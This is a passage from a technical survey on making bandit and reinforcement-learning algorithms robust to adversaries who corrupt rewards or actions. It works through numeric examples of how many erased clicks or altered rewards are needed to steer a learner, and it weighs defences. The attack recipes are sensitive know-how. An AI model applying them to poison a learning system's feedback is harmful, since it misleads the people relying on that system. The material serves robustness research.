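In each of those rounds the site loses 0.3(1 − ρ) clicks on average, and in each later round it loses 0.3ρ. The total is

regret ≈ C/ρ − 2C + 0.3ρT

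as long as A recovers before the run ends. If it does not, regret is 0.3(1 − ρ)T.

| ρ | Rounds in which A looks worse | Clean regret | Regret at C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | all 100,000 | 600 | 29,400 |
| 0.05 | 66,700 | 1,500 | 19,500 |
| 0.1 | 33,300 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.18 | 18,300 | 5,480 | 8,950 |
| 0.3 | 11,100 | 9,000 | 10,300 |

Regret is lowest at ρ = √(C/(0.3T)), or about 0.18. At that value, a site facing an adversary with 1,000 erasures still falls almost 9,000 clicks short, about 5,500 because of exploration and 3,500 because of the attack.

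The best rate rises with the square root of the budget. It is 0.018 for 10 erasures, with a regret of about 1,080, and 0.058 for 100 erasures, with a regret of about 3,260. At 7,500 erasures it reaches 0.5, where the site tosses a coin and ignores the clicks.

A designer rarely knows the adversary's budget, C, or whether anyone will attack. Suppose an adversary with C = 1,000 attacks with probability q. If q is below about 12 per cent, the site loses least on average by exploring as little as it can and accepting total capture if the attack comes. Above that, an exploration rate of √(qC/(0.3T)) is better. This calculation treats q as fixed, but a site that an adversary could capture by erasing one click in a thousand would probably attract more adversaries than a site that resists.

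By the same formula, A stays behind for the whole run if C/(0.3ρ) is at least T, so the adversary needs a budget of 0.3ρT to steer the learner until the end. This budget equals the clean regret, as it does for a decaying schedule, but with a constant ρ both grow in proportion to T.

The site therefore does better in longer runs if the budget does not grow with them. With ρ = 0.05 and 1,000 erasures, the site collects 61 per cent of the possible clicks from 100,000 readers, well below the 90 per cent in the guarantee. From 10 million readers it collects 96.6 per cent.

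### More actions, less protection

With two actions, each extra click of regret the designer accepts in the absence of an attack forces the adversary to corrupt one more click. As the number of actions K grows, each click of regret forces less corruption, because the designer has to spread exploration over all the actions while the adversary only has to suppress those better than the target.

Suppose the site has 100 articles, and readers click on A half the time and on each of the others one time in five. With ε = 0.1, ρ is 0.001. The site uses 9.9 per cent of its choices for exploration and loses about 2,970 clicks in 100,000 rounds. But it shows A only about 100 times if A looks bad, so an adversary can keep A looking bad for the whole run by erasing 30 clicks. The site now loses 99 clicks for each click the adversary must erase. The competitive ratio is the same as before because the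 guarantee covers only budgets that eventually fall below every fixed share of T, and 30 clicks is still a fixed share, though a smaller one.

A designer can improve the rate by using information other than the rewards to remove actions that could not plausibly be best. Removing actions because their recorded rewards are low would bring back the original weakness.

### Softmax explores least where the adversary needs it to

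The survey *Reinforcement Learning* objects that uniform random picks try a clearly hopeless action as often as a promising one, and it suggests softmax as a refinement. Softmax loses less reward on untampered data, as the one reader in 4,100 shows, but during an attack the adversary decides which action looks hopeless.

If the adversary erases every click on A, A's relative estimate is 0. With λ = 13.9, the softmax rule then shows A to about one reader in a million. In a run of 100,000 readers, it will probably never show A again, and exhausting the adversary's budget of 1,000 would take about two billion readers. With the proof's more cautious λ of 40, the rule would show A about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ readers. The guarantee holds for this rule, but it requires too many readers to help any real site.

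A smaller λ helps. The next table applies the same attack to the softmax rule, again using averages.

| λ | Clean regret | Erased clicks that keep B ahead for the whole run | Regret at C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,600 | 9,200 | 12,100 |
| 2 | 6,900 | 4,600 | 11,500 |
| 3 | 4,300 | 2,000 | 16,700 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 300 | 29,800 |

In every row, the adversary needs to erase fewer clicks than the site's clean regret, about 13 per cent fewer at λ = 1 and about 79 per cent fewer at λ = 5. With a clean regret of 1,400, the smoothed rule would force the adversary to erase 1,400 clicks, compared with about 300 here. The best λ against this attack is about 1.7, but its regret of 11,300 is worse than the smoothed rule's 8,950.

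Softmax also has a weakness even without an adversary. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) proves that standard softmax exploration ("Boltzmann exploration") is suboptimal in ordinary bandits under any schedule that only raises or only lowers the sharpness. *MaxInfoRL* (2024), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, attributes this to softmax ignoring how uncertain its estimates are. It treats an average of 0 after three showings the same as an average of 0 after three thousand. An adversary can exploit this, sometimes by erasing only a click or two at the start. UCB at least returns to actions it has hardly tried.

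Some theory does link softmax to robustness. Many reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, which leads to softmax-like behaviour. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the resulting policy is also optimal for a problem in which an adversary picks the worst-case reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, identify the limited set of reward changes this covers. These results concern a policy that hedges against a bounded error in its rewards. Over many rounds, a bandit adversary can push A's estimated reward from 0.5 to 0, a much larger error than a sharp softmax hedges against.

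### Paying when nobody attacks

Constant exploration makes regret grow linearly even without an adversary. A site with ρ = 0.05 keeps losing 1,500 clicks per 100,000 readers, and most sites may never face a serious attack.

Zuo answers that an action-aware adversary can force linear regret on any low-regret learner, so a learner can only choose where to incur it. This holds in the worst case, but it doesn't show that a particular site should keep exploring at a fixed rate. A site with 100,000 readers and ρ = 0.05 is protected against budgets of up to about 1,500. If it expects nobody to erase more than 50 clicks, it is exploring more than it needs to, and if it expects 5,000, its exploration gives it very little protection.

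A constant rate is also more than many designers need. Only a constant ρ can withstand every budget that shrinks to zero as a share of T, because if ρ itself shrinks to zero, the 0.3ρT needed for capture is such a budget. A designer who accepts clean regret of order T^0.75, one of the intermediate levels that He and colleagues consider, would set ρ = T^(−1/4). With 10 million readers, that gives a rate of 1.8 per cent. The clean regret and the budget needed for capture are then both about 53,000, compared with 150,000 at a constant 5 per cent.

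Another reply is to change the benchmark. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) studies phone apps that decide when to send a user a health message. Users may lose interest if they get too few messages, and feel overwhelmed or stop noticing them if they get too many. The designers therefore keep the probability of sending a message between a minimum and a maximum, and they measure regret against the best policy that obeys the same limits. By this measure, the smoothed rule's long-run loss on the two-article site is zero. The site still misses the 1,500 clicks, so the benchmark is fair only if the designer has an independent reason for the limits.

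Health studies often use learners that never stop exploring. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a learner that sends suggestions for physical activity, with upper and lower limits on the probability of sending one. The limits let the designers compare policies on the data afterwards and stop the learner from locking itself into one policy. In *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), the probability of acting always stays between 0.2 and 0.8. On the two-article site, a floor of 0.2 would give a regret of 9,000 against the adversary with 1,000 erasures, which is very close to the best achievable with a fixed rate. Studies with such limits already accept the regret that constant exploration adds, so they get this protection even if their designers weren't thinking about tampering.

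MiWaves also combines a smooth rule with a real floor. It modifies Thompson sampling by replacing the usual hard cut-off between "better" and "worse" with a logistic curve, the two-action form of softmax, that levels off at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) also uses a logistic curve. Both teams chose it so that the learner's probabilities would be similar if somebody repeated the study, since they could fluctuate greatly with a hard cut-off. Such a curve still responds to rewards between its limits, so an adversary can push an action's probability down to the floor, but no further.

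### When a random choice does harm

A lost click does little harm. But if A and B were medical treatments, ρ = 0.05 would mean knowingly giving one patient in twenty the treatment that looks worse, long after the evidence seemed clear. The competitive ratio measures only average reward, so it does not reflect this difference in harm.

Exploration protects the learner by picking actions that look like mistakes, so a rule against exploring any action that looks dangerous weakens that protection. If the site drops an action after enough bad results, an adversary who can fake bad results can remove any action it likes. A designer can safely exclude an action only on evidence the adversary cannot alter, such as an earlier trial or human review. Where no such evidence exists and a wrong choice could do serious damage, a fixed exploration rate is hard to justify, and the money is probably better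 spent verifying some of the rewards.

### If the adversary cannot see the draw

These tradeoffs all assume an action-aware adversary. *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2023) studies a similar rule against an action-blind adversary in ad auctions. With a fixed probability ε, the site shows a random ad for free, and it learns only from those rounds. Because it doesn't learn from the rounds in which it sells ads, advertisers have no incentive to bid dishonestly to influence what it learns.

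Without user data to personalise the ads, the rule's regret is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) + C up to logarithmic factors, where C is the number of rounds the adversary tampers with, and the site does not have to know C. The tampering adds only a term proportional to C because the adversary cannot pick out the rounds the site learns from. If the site learns from 2 per cent of rounds, only about 2 per cent of the tampering reaches its estimates, so the tampered share of its data is about the same as the tampered share of all rounds. Xu and colleagues contrast this with a rule that explores first and then commits, whose public schedule lets the adversary concentrate on the exploratory rounds and cause linear regret.

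On the two-article site, an action-blind adversary with 1,000 erasures would keep A behind for only about 3,333 rounds, whatever the exploration rate. With ρ = 0.05, the site's regret would be about 2,400 instead of 19,500. At the rate Xu and colleagues recommend, the site would show a random article to 2.4 per cent of readers (ρ = 0.012). That is ample if the adversary has to act before seeing which article the site shows, but an adversary who can see it first would keep A behind for this learner's whole run by erasing about 360 clicks.

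## Rules built to withstand a stated budget

A learner that explores at a fixed rate keeps losing reward long after it has enough data to avoid being misled by an attack. A designer who can put an upper bound on the adversary's budget can avoid much of that loss by having the learner stop exploring once a budget of that size could no longer mislead it. Lykouris and colleagues proposed such a rule for action-blind adversaries, and Wang and colleagues proved that it is close to optimal against action-aware ones.

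### Dropping an action only when tampering cannot explain the difference

The rule is a form of successive elimination. The learner keeps a list of surviving actions, tries each of them once per pass, and drops any action whose average falls too far behind. The ordinary version drops an action when bad luck can no longer explain the shortfall. The robust version also allows for tampering. After N tries of each survivor, it drops an action if

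action's recorded average < best recorded average − 2 × ( √(log(2KT/δ) / N) + C/N )

where C is the stated budget and δ is a small failure probability. The square root allows for luck. The term C/N allows for the adversary, because changes that add up to C can shift an average of N rewards by at most C/N. The factor of 2 is there because one average may be too low while the other is too high.

This rule makes no random draws, so the adversary always knows which action comes next. That knowledge does not help, because the margin is set as if the adversary used its whole budget to distort the averages the learner compares.

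Suppose the two-article site states a budget of C = 1,000 and sets δ = K/T, which is 0.00002. The luck term is 4.87/√N. If nobody tampers, A leads by 0.3, and the site drops B when the margin falls below that lead, after about 9,900 showings of each article. Regret is about 3,000. An adversary who erases 1,000 of A's clicks cuts A's lead to 0.3 − 1,000/N. The site then drops B after at most about 13,800 showings of each article, with regret of about 4,100, and shows A to the remaining 72,000 readers. These figures use averages, and with the worst luck that the margin allows for, B could last for about 18,900 showings.

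Against this attack, the best fixed exploration rate gave a regret of almost 9,000. The site that alternated for 10,000 rounds and then settled had a regret of only 1,500, but its trial period happened to suit a gap of 0.3. If the gap were 0.1, erasing 1,000 clicks over A's 5,000 trial showings would lower A's average by 0.2, more than the gap, and the site would settle on the wrong article. The elimination rule can be used without knowing the gap. With a gap of 0.1 and no attack, it would show each article about 39,300 times, for a regret of about 3,900.

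Regret changes so little because the gap nearly cancels out. To make the tampering term small enough, the learner must try an action about 2C/gap times, or 3C/gap under attack, and each try costs one gap. Tampering therefore adds about 2C to 3C per suboptimal action, whatever the gap. Wang and colleagues prove that total regret is at most of order

(sum of log T / gap over the suboptimal actions) + KC

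The earlier analysis by Lykouris and colleagues had C/gap for each action instead of C.

### Why the factor of K is unavoidable

Wang and colleagues also prove that an action-aware adversary can force regret of order KC on any learner, even one that knows C. Their argument holds even when rewards have no noise. Suppose a site has ten articles, one of which gives a reward of exactly 0.5 at every showing while the other nine give 0, and the site doesn't know which one is good. The adversary changes every reward to 0, so a budget of 1,000 hides the good article until it has been shown 2,000 times.

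After 10,000 rounds, at least five articles have been shown at most 2,000 times each. Whatever rule the learner uses, the good article could be one of those five. If it is, the learner has recorded only zeros and missed at least 8,000 payments of 0.5, a loss of 4,000. With K articles, the same argument gives a loss of about (K/2 − 1) × C.

An adversary that can't see the action first would have to spend 0.5 in every round, so its budget of 1,000 would run out after 2,000 rounds, and the site could lose at most 1,000 in that time. Seeing the action first therefore lets an adversary do about K times as much damage with the same budget.

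The advantage is smaller in linear bandits, where each action has d features. According to Di and Gu's comparison, no rule can avoid a dC term against an action-aware adversary, but the term falls to √d × C against an action-blind one.

### Stating the wrong budget

The next table shows results for the elimination rule on the two-article site with four stated budgets. The last column gives the smallest total change that makes the site drop A. All figures are averages.

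| Stated budget | Clean regret | Regret if the adversary erases that many clicks | Total change that removes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 120 |
| 100 | 660 | 800 | 510 |
| 1,000 | 2,970 | 4,140 | 3,200 |
| 5,000 | 11,900 | 15,000 | 14,300 |

If the designer overstates the budget, the site loses a little over two clicks for each unit of excess, even if nobody attacks. With a stated budget of 5,000, an adversary who erases 5,000 clicks prevents the site from dropping either article in 100,000 rounds, and the site does no better than if it chose between them at random.

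Stating too low a budget can do much more harm. Wang and colleagues warn that regret may become linear in T once the true budget exceeds the stated one. This site has some slack, because the margin counts C/N once for each article and the adversary can use its budget only once. But an adversary who can make about 3,200 changes can defeat a rule with a stated budget of 1,000. The adversary needs the fewest changes if it erases every click on A and records a click every time B is shown. Adding clicks to B is worthwhile here, unlike against the earlier rules, because the site shows both articles equally often until it drops one.

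The site drops A after showing each article about 2,500 times and ends with a regret of about 29,000. It never recovers, because a rule that settles for good doesn't try a dropped article again.

### When nobody can state a budget

A designer who doesn't know the adversary's budget could set the stated budget to √(T/K), which is about 224 on the two-article site. Wang and colleagues show that regret then stays at about √(KT) if the true budget is at most on the order of √(T/K), but can grow linearly in T if it is larger. They also offer a phased rule that makes this jump in regret less abrupt.

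Each phase of this rule is twice as long as the one before. The learner divides the phase equally among the surviving actions, then applies the elimination test to that phase's rewards alone. The stated budget starts at √(T/K) and later halves each phase. On the two-article site, the first phase shows each article once. The stated budget is 224 for the first eight phases, then 128, 64, 32 and so on, down to 1 in the last.

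Halving the stated budget looks reckless, but the phases also get longer, which limits how far the adversary can shift an average. If a budget of C makes the learner drop the best action in a phase of L rounds, some action whose mean is within about 2CK/L of the best survives. The stated budget is below the true one only in roughly the last log₂ C phases. Because each phase is twice as long as the one before, the loss also doubles each time, and over log₂ C phases it grows by a factor of C. Total regret is therefore of order

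√(KT) + KC²

up to logarithmic factors. The square is the price of near-optimal clean regret, which always comes with a breaking budget of about √T.

On the two-article site without an attack, the phased rule drops B after its eleventh or twelfth phase, with a regret of about 600 or 1,200. The adversary can best attack in the tenth phase, when the site shows each article 512 times with a stated budget of 64. If the adversary erases A's 256 clicks and adds about 200 to B, the site drops A for good. This is consistent with the theorem, because at the attack's budget of 460, KC² is far larger than the number of readers. The theorem guarantees nothing at the running example's budget of 1,000.

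Wang and colleagues' other approach is to run about log₂ T copies of an elimination rule with stated budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, while a second bandit rule learns which copy to follow. One version has regret of order √(KC) × T^(2/3). Its clean regret is higher than the phased rule's, but its regret grows more slowly than T for budgets between √T and T^(2/3), where the phased rule has no guarantee. Some methods of this kind don't work against an action-aware adversary. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* points out that COBE, for example, requires the adversary to commit before the learner picks a copy.

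Wang and colleagues tested their rules on ten actions with success rates from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds. The adversary used Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB with budgets of up to 9,000. The elimination rules that were given the budget kept regret growing more slowly than T in every case. Among the rules that weren't given it, only those that choose between copies still did so at 9,000. The phased rule did so at 6,000, far above √T, which is about 450 here, probably because the attack wasn't designed to exploit the phases.

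### Randomised rules for an adversary who must commit first

A learner that chooses at random can tolerate much larger budgets, even unknown ones, against an action-blind adversary. Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of successive elimination. In each round, the learner follows the slow copy with probability 1/C, where C is the budget, and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary can't tell which copy will receive its false data, so on average only about one unit of its budget reaches the slow copy. Whenever the slow copy drops an action, the fast copy must drop it too.

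If the budget C is unknown, the learner runs about log T copies and follows copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Whatever the budget, at least one copy is slow enough to withstand it. Regret is at most of order KC × (sum of 1/gap), with extra logarithmic factors. In a short run, a slow copy is of little use because it gets too little data. With C = 1,000 on the two-article site, the slow copy gets about 100 of the 100,000 readers, but it needs more than 2,000 to tell the articles apart.

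Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the copies with a single rule, BARBAR, which never permanently drops an action. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. If an action's estimated gap in one epoch was g, BARBAR picks it a number of times proportional to 1/g² in the next, in random order. Each epoch's plan uses only data from the epoch before, so false data soon lose their influence. The regret is of order KC plus (log T)² terms, and the rule doesn't require C as an input.

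The random order protects the learner because it dilutes the tampering over the whole epoch. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and the site shows A in 100 of them, chosen at random. An action-blind adversary who changes A's reward in 100 rounds will affect about one of the rounds in which A is shown, and so shift A's average by about 0.01. Gupta and colleagues prove that, apart from an allowance for chance, the shift is very unlikely to exceed twice the tampering divided by the length of the epoch.

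An action-aware adversary can wait for A's 100 showings and erase the 50 or so clicks they produce, which lowers A's average from 0.5 to 0. As with Exp3, each change has 1/p times as much effect as it would if the adversary couldn't see the action, where p is the probability of the action. The slow copy of Lykouris and colleagues has the same weakness. Once the fast copy has dropped A, every showing of A comes from the slow copy, so an action-aware adversary can use its whole budget on those showings.

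### Cheaper rules, with the same blind spot

Gupta and colleagues left open whether a learner that doesn't know C could reduce the KC term to C. The factor of K arises because an adversary can lengthen BARBAR's epochs. If the adversary makes several bad actions look good in one epoch, the rule schedules many more picks of them in the next. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the epoch lengths in advance and give all spare rounds to the action that looks best. Their rule, BARBAT, has regret of order C plus (log T)² terms. Hu and Chen present this as answering the open question, although Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, list two earlier rules whose corruption term was already of order C.

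BARBAT also works when a site can update its choices only occasionally. With T readers split into M batches, tampering adds regret of order C × T^(1/(M+3)). For seven batches and 100,000 readers, that is about 3.2 times C, ignoring constants.

Zimmert and Seldin's *Tsallis-INF* (2018) is a relative of Exp3 that lowers the probability of a poor action more gradually. Its regret bound seems to grow only with √C:

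(sum of log T / gap) + √( C × (sum of log T / gap) )

*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) reduces the logarithmic factors further. But these bounds measure regret on the tampered rewards, and Liu and colleagues point out that converting the bound to genuine rewards adds a term of order C. No rule can avoid such a term, because an adversary can make two articles look identical for C rounds when one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The learner can then only guess, and it loses about C/2 in reward.

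Liu and colleagues themselves study SAMBA, a policy-gradient rule. It stores no averages, only the probability of each action, and adjusts those probabilities directly after each reward. Call the action with the highest probability the leader. If the learner picks another action a and receives a reward R, then

p_a increases by α × p_a × R

If it picks the leader, every other action's probability falls:

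p_a decreases by α × p_a² × R / p_leader

The leader gets the remaining probability. The step size α must be below gap/(best mean − gap), so in general the designer needs some idea of the smallest gap. Each false reward enters the calculation only once, and the learner can undo its effect in a number of rounds proportional to its size. Liu and colleagues prove regret of order (K log T + C)/gap with C unknown. They call this asymptotically optimal, which is true for a fixed gap, but the C/gap term is much larger than C when the gap is small.

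How well SAMBA withstands corruption depends heavily on whether the adversary acts before or after seeing which article the site shows. Suppose α = 0.5 on the two-article site. An action-blind adversary with a budget of 1,000 can erase A's clicks for the first 2,000 rounds, which pushes A's probability down to about 1 in 200. A then needs about 3,000 more rounds on average to regain the lead, and total regret is around 1,500. An action-aware adversary can erase every click on A with only about 40 erasures in the whole run, because the site shows A only about 80 times.

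A rule that chooses actions at random can withstand an action-aware adversary if something other than the randomness protects it. Di and Gu's rule draws its actions at random, but it limits how much one reward can move the estimates instead of dividing each reward by the action's probability. Each action has its own limit, and the designer must know C to set it. For a continuous range of actions, their method reaches the best possible growth rate, but the number of test actions it needs grows exponentially with d, so there is still no practical version.

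### Medians, when most of each action's data are clean

A budget doesn't describe every attack. A radio jammer, for instance, may disrupt only some transmissions but disrupt those completely. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary who, with probability ρ in each round, can change the reward by any amount. A median barely moves after a single enormous change that could ruin an average.

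Replacing averages with medians does not by itself protect UCB. If the adversary gets to act when the learner first tries the best action, it can record a huge negative reward. That reward is the median of a single sample, so UCB never tries the action again. Guan and colleagues therefore force the learner to try every action a number of times that grows with log t. Their median version of epsilon-greedy already explores enough without this change. Both rules have regret of order log T, regardless of the size of the adversary's changes, as long as ρ is below a threshold that depends on how far apart the medians are.

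For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the proof covers

ρ < Φ( smallest gap / 4σ ) − 1/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Guan and colleagues simulated ten actions with σ = 1 and a smallest gap of 2, for which the threshold is about 0.19. Regret grew logarithmically at ρ = 0.125 and also at 0.3, well beyond what the proof covers. UCB with medians but no forced exploration had linear regret in both cases. In a test with real radios, five channels and a jammer that cut signal quality by 40 decibels, both median rules learned to choose the best channel almost every time within 2,000 rounds.

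The result depends on the adversary being unable to choose which rounds it corrupts. With the simulation's settings, median epsilon-greedy explores each action about 80 times in 100,000 rounds. An adversary who could pick those rounds would need to falsify only about 40 of the best action's rewards to control its median, which is half of the data on that action but 0.04 per cent of all rounds.

Medians also work less well when every reward is 0 or 1, as on the two-article site. B's median is 0 and A's is on the border between 0 and 1, so the medians hardly separate the articles. The site could group readers and take the median of the groups' click rates, but one false click would then change a whole group's rate.

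### Checking a few rewards at the source

Rangi and colleagues let the learner pay to see the true reward, for example through a secure channel or an audit. Their simplest rule, Secure-ETC, checks every reward while it explores. Once it has identified the best action with a failure probability of 1/T, it commits to that action and ignores all later rewards, so no amount of later falsification can change its choice. Regret is of order (sum of log T / gap), and the expected number of checks is of order (sum of log T / gap²).

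On the two-article site, the elimination rule with a stated budget of zero can serve as the exploration phase. It needs about 1,050 showings of each article, so the site would check about 2,100 rewards, or 2 per cent of the total. Its regret would be about 320 whatever the adversary's budget, compared with 4,100 for the unverified rule against 1,000 erasures. Committing permanently to one article assumes that click rates stay the same, so the site has to explore and check again if readers' tastes change.

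Rangi and colleagues also prove that any rule that keeps regret at order log T against every attack needs at least order log T checks. The number of checks depends on the gap, however, which the designer doesn't know in advance. If the learner has a fixed allowance of n checks and the adversary has no limit, the learner's regret is at least of order T√(K/n) on some problems with small gaps. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the sum of checks and regret on the hardest problems is at least of order T^(2/3), whatever the allowance.

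A learner with a limited number of checks can do better when the adversary's budget is also limited. Secure-BARBAR uses all its checks first. If an action's later average falls outside a permitted range around its verified average, the rule moves it to the nearest edge of that range. For a fixed number of actions, tampering adds regret of at most order C or T/√n, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors, where C is the adversary's budget, T is the number of rounds and n is the number of checks. This bound holds only for action-blind adversaries, but Rangi and colleagues describe a way to extend it to action-aware ones when the designer knows C. How to use limited checks efficiently against an action-aware adversary with an unknown budget remains an open problem.

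## Reinforcement learning with states: proofs about exploration under attack

In a bandit, showing one article has no effect on what the site can show next. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent is in some state, and its action there affects both its reward and its next state. It therefore has to learn a policy that specifies an action for every state, and it values an action by the immediate reward plus the rewards that become reachable later. Many proofs divide time into episodes of H steps, each with a fresh start. T is then the number of episodes, and regret is the gap between the agent's total reward and that of the best policy.

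With states, the adversary wants the agent to follow a whole target policy. Exploration also becomes harder, because the agent can't try an action in a state it never reaches.

### A three-page site

Suppose the two-article site moves A to the third page of a series. Every reader starts on page 1. On pages 1 and 2 the site can show B, which ends the visit, or send the reader to the next page. On page 3 it can show A or B. Readers still click on A half the time, but B's click rate halves with each page, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05. The best policy sends everyone to page 3 and shows them A.

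On each page, the site takes the option that looks better with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. Without tampering, it loses about 5,400 clicks over 100,000 readers, compared with 1,500 when both articles were on one page, because a single exploratory pick on any page keeps the reader from seeing A.

Suppose an action-aware adversary has made B look better on every page. The site then shows A only after three exploratory picks in a row, which happens on one visit in 8,000, or 12 or 13 times in the run. Erasing about six clicks is enough to hide A, and the site loses about 30,500 clicks as a result. In the bandit, the adversary had to erase at least 1,500 clicks to control the same learner.

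If the site accepts rewards below zero, the adversary could also tamper on page 1 or 2, but this would take a larger total change. The figures are averages that leave out the first few visits, before the site has settled on a policy.

| Page | Reward the adversary lowers | How often the site takes that option | Smallest total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Going on to page 2 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 | Going on to page 3 | 250 | 100 |
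| 3 | Showing A | 12.5 | 6 |

Tampering on page 3 takes the least effort because its effect spreads to the earlier pages. Once A appears worthless, continuing from page 2 also appears worthless, and then so does continuing from page 1. The site then reaches pages 2 and 3 only by accident, so it collects almost no data that could correct the error.

Exploration bonuses help if they also spread to earlier steps. UCBVI, a version of UCB for MDPs, adds a bonus to rarely tried actions and includes it in the value of every earlier step that leads to them. An option the site has hardly tried on page 3 therefore raises the site's estimate of the value of the link on page 1. With a bonus as large as UCB's in the bandit, the site would show A hundreds of times under this attack instead of a dozen.

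### Small changes that cannot steer Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the entry for the action it took towards

reward + γ × (highest value in the next state)

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied an adversary who sees this table and each action, and can raise or lower every reward by up to Δ. The adversary has no total budget. The cost of an attack is the number of steps at which the agent's greedy policy differs from the target.

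Changing every reward by Δ shifts a value by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which adds up to Δ/(1 − γ). If that shift is less than half the gap between the best and second-best action in every state, the agent still ends up with the best policy. So the agent is safe if

Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest gap) / 2

and Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary can enforce the target if

Δ > (1 + γ) × (largest lead over the target action) / 2

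With γ = 0.9 and a single gap, the second threshold is 19 times the first. On the three-page site, for an adversary who wants B on page 1, the thresholds are about 0.010 and 0.195. The true limit, calculated directly, is about 0.055, because a visit lasts at most three steps and the adversary can alter only the three rewards on the way to A and the reward for B. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues on a chain of five states, the thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132, and attacks with Δ = 0.1, which lies between them, also succeeded.

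The safety result requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If exploration stopped, an early false value could remain uncorrected. Constant exploration therefore protects the agent from small changes, however long they continue, but not from changes above the upper threshold. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ clearly in value.

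Above that threshold, exploration determines how long the attack takes. The simplest attack changes the reward for each action in each state by a fixed amount. To learn from the altered rewards, the agent first has to try every action in every state, and with epsilon-greedy exploration the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

A faster attack watches the agent's table and uses the rewards as bait, leading the agent to one target state after another, the most distant first. Its bound on the number of steps contains the factor

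(number of actions / ε)^k

where k is the number of states in which the adversary has a target. The power arises because the agent may have to pass through states where the adversary has already fixed its action, which it can do only by exploring. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each target state multiplies this factor by 20, and with ε = 0.01 by 200. More exploration therefore helps this adversary, who has unlimited changes to make and wants to finish quickly. Under a limited total budget, it had the opposite effect.

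On the five-state chain, the fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 left the agent off target for about 9,400 of 100,000 steps, compared with about 30 for the adaptive attack with Δ = 1. On chains of 3 to 12 states, the time off target grew roughly in proportion to the number of states under adaptive attacks and exponentially under the best fixed attack. But when the adversary could make only small changes (Δ = 0.1), adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

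### When changing rewards is not enough

A range limit made UCB harder to steer in a bandit. In an MDP, it can make some targets unreachable. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with an example of two states and two steps. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the adversary wants the agent to stay where it is:

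| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 |

Staying twice from the first state earns 0.5. The adversary can reduce the reward for moving to zero, but an agent that moves and then stays in the second state still earns 0.6. Moving therefore looks better than the target action even after the largest cut, because it leads to a better state.

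The example depends on the rule that the adversary never changes the reward of a target action. As in bandits, this rule usually keeps the total change small. But if every episode starts in the first state, a steered agent rarely reaches the second. An adversary who lowered the reward for staying there to 0.1 would succeed, and would have to tamper only on those rare visits. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* allows changes of this kind in states that the target policy never visits. Whether a problem resists attack therefore depends partly on where episodes begin and on whether the adversary cares what the agent does in every state.

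Replacing actions without changing rewards fails in the same example. If the agent chooses to move, the adversary can make it stay instead. Both choices then earn 0.5, so the adversary cannot make the target look better than the alternative.

With both powers, the adversary can always succeed. Whenever the agent picks a non-target action, the adversary replaces it with the target action and sets the reward to 0. The agent's choice then has no effect on the next state, so a punished action can't lead to a better state than the target action would. By the same argument as for Exp3, the number of non-target choices is at most about the agent's clean regret divided by the target's lowest mean reward. For learners with clean regret of order √T, the number of replaced actions and the total change to rewards are both of order √T. The adversary doesn't need to know the rewards, the transitions or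 the learning rule. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no attack with a budget of lower order works against every such learner.

If rewards can take any value, changing them is enough. For a non-target action in step h, the adversary records approximately

(target's reward) − (a small margin) − (H − h) × (highest mean − lowest mean)

The last term outweighs anything the agent could gain in the remaining steps, so the adversary doesn't need to know where the action leads. On page 1 of the three-page site, an adversary who knew the click rates would record slightly less than −0.8 for going on to page 2, although anything below −0.3 would be enough. This attack also needs a total change of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with an extra factor of H.

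### Replacing the action itself

An adversary who changes rewards can falsify the result when a site explores by picking A, but the reader still sees A. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, study an adversary who instead shows the reader something else when the site picks A. The site then records the reader's response as a response to A. The budget is the number of choices the adversary replaces.

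Exploration no longer guarantees that readers see A. The learner that picks the other article 5 per cent of the time still picks A, but the adversary can replace every one of those picks. The capture limit of 95 per cent now applies only to the site's choices, not to what readers see.

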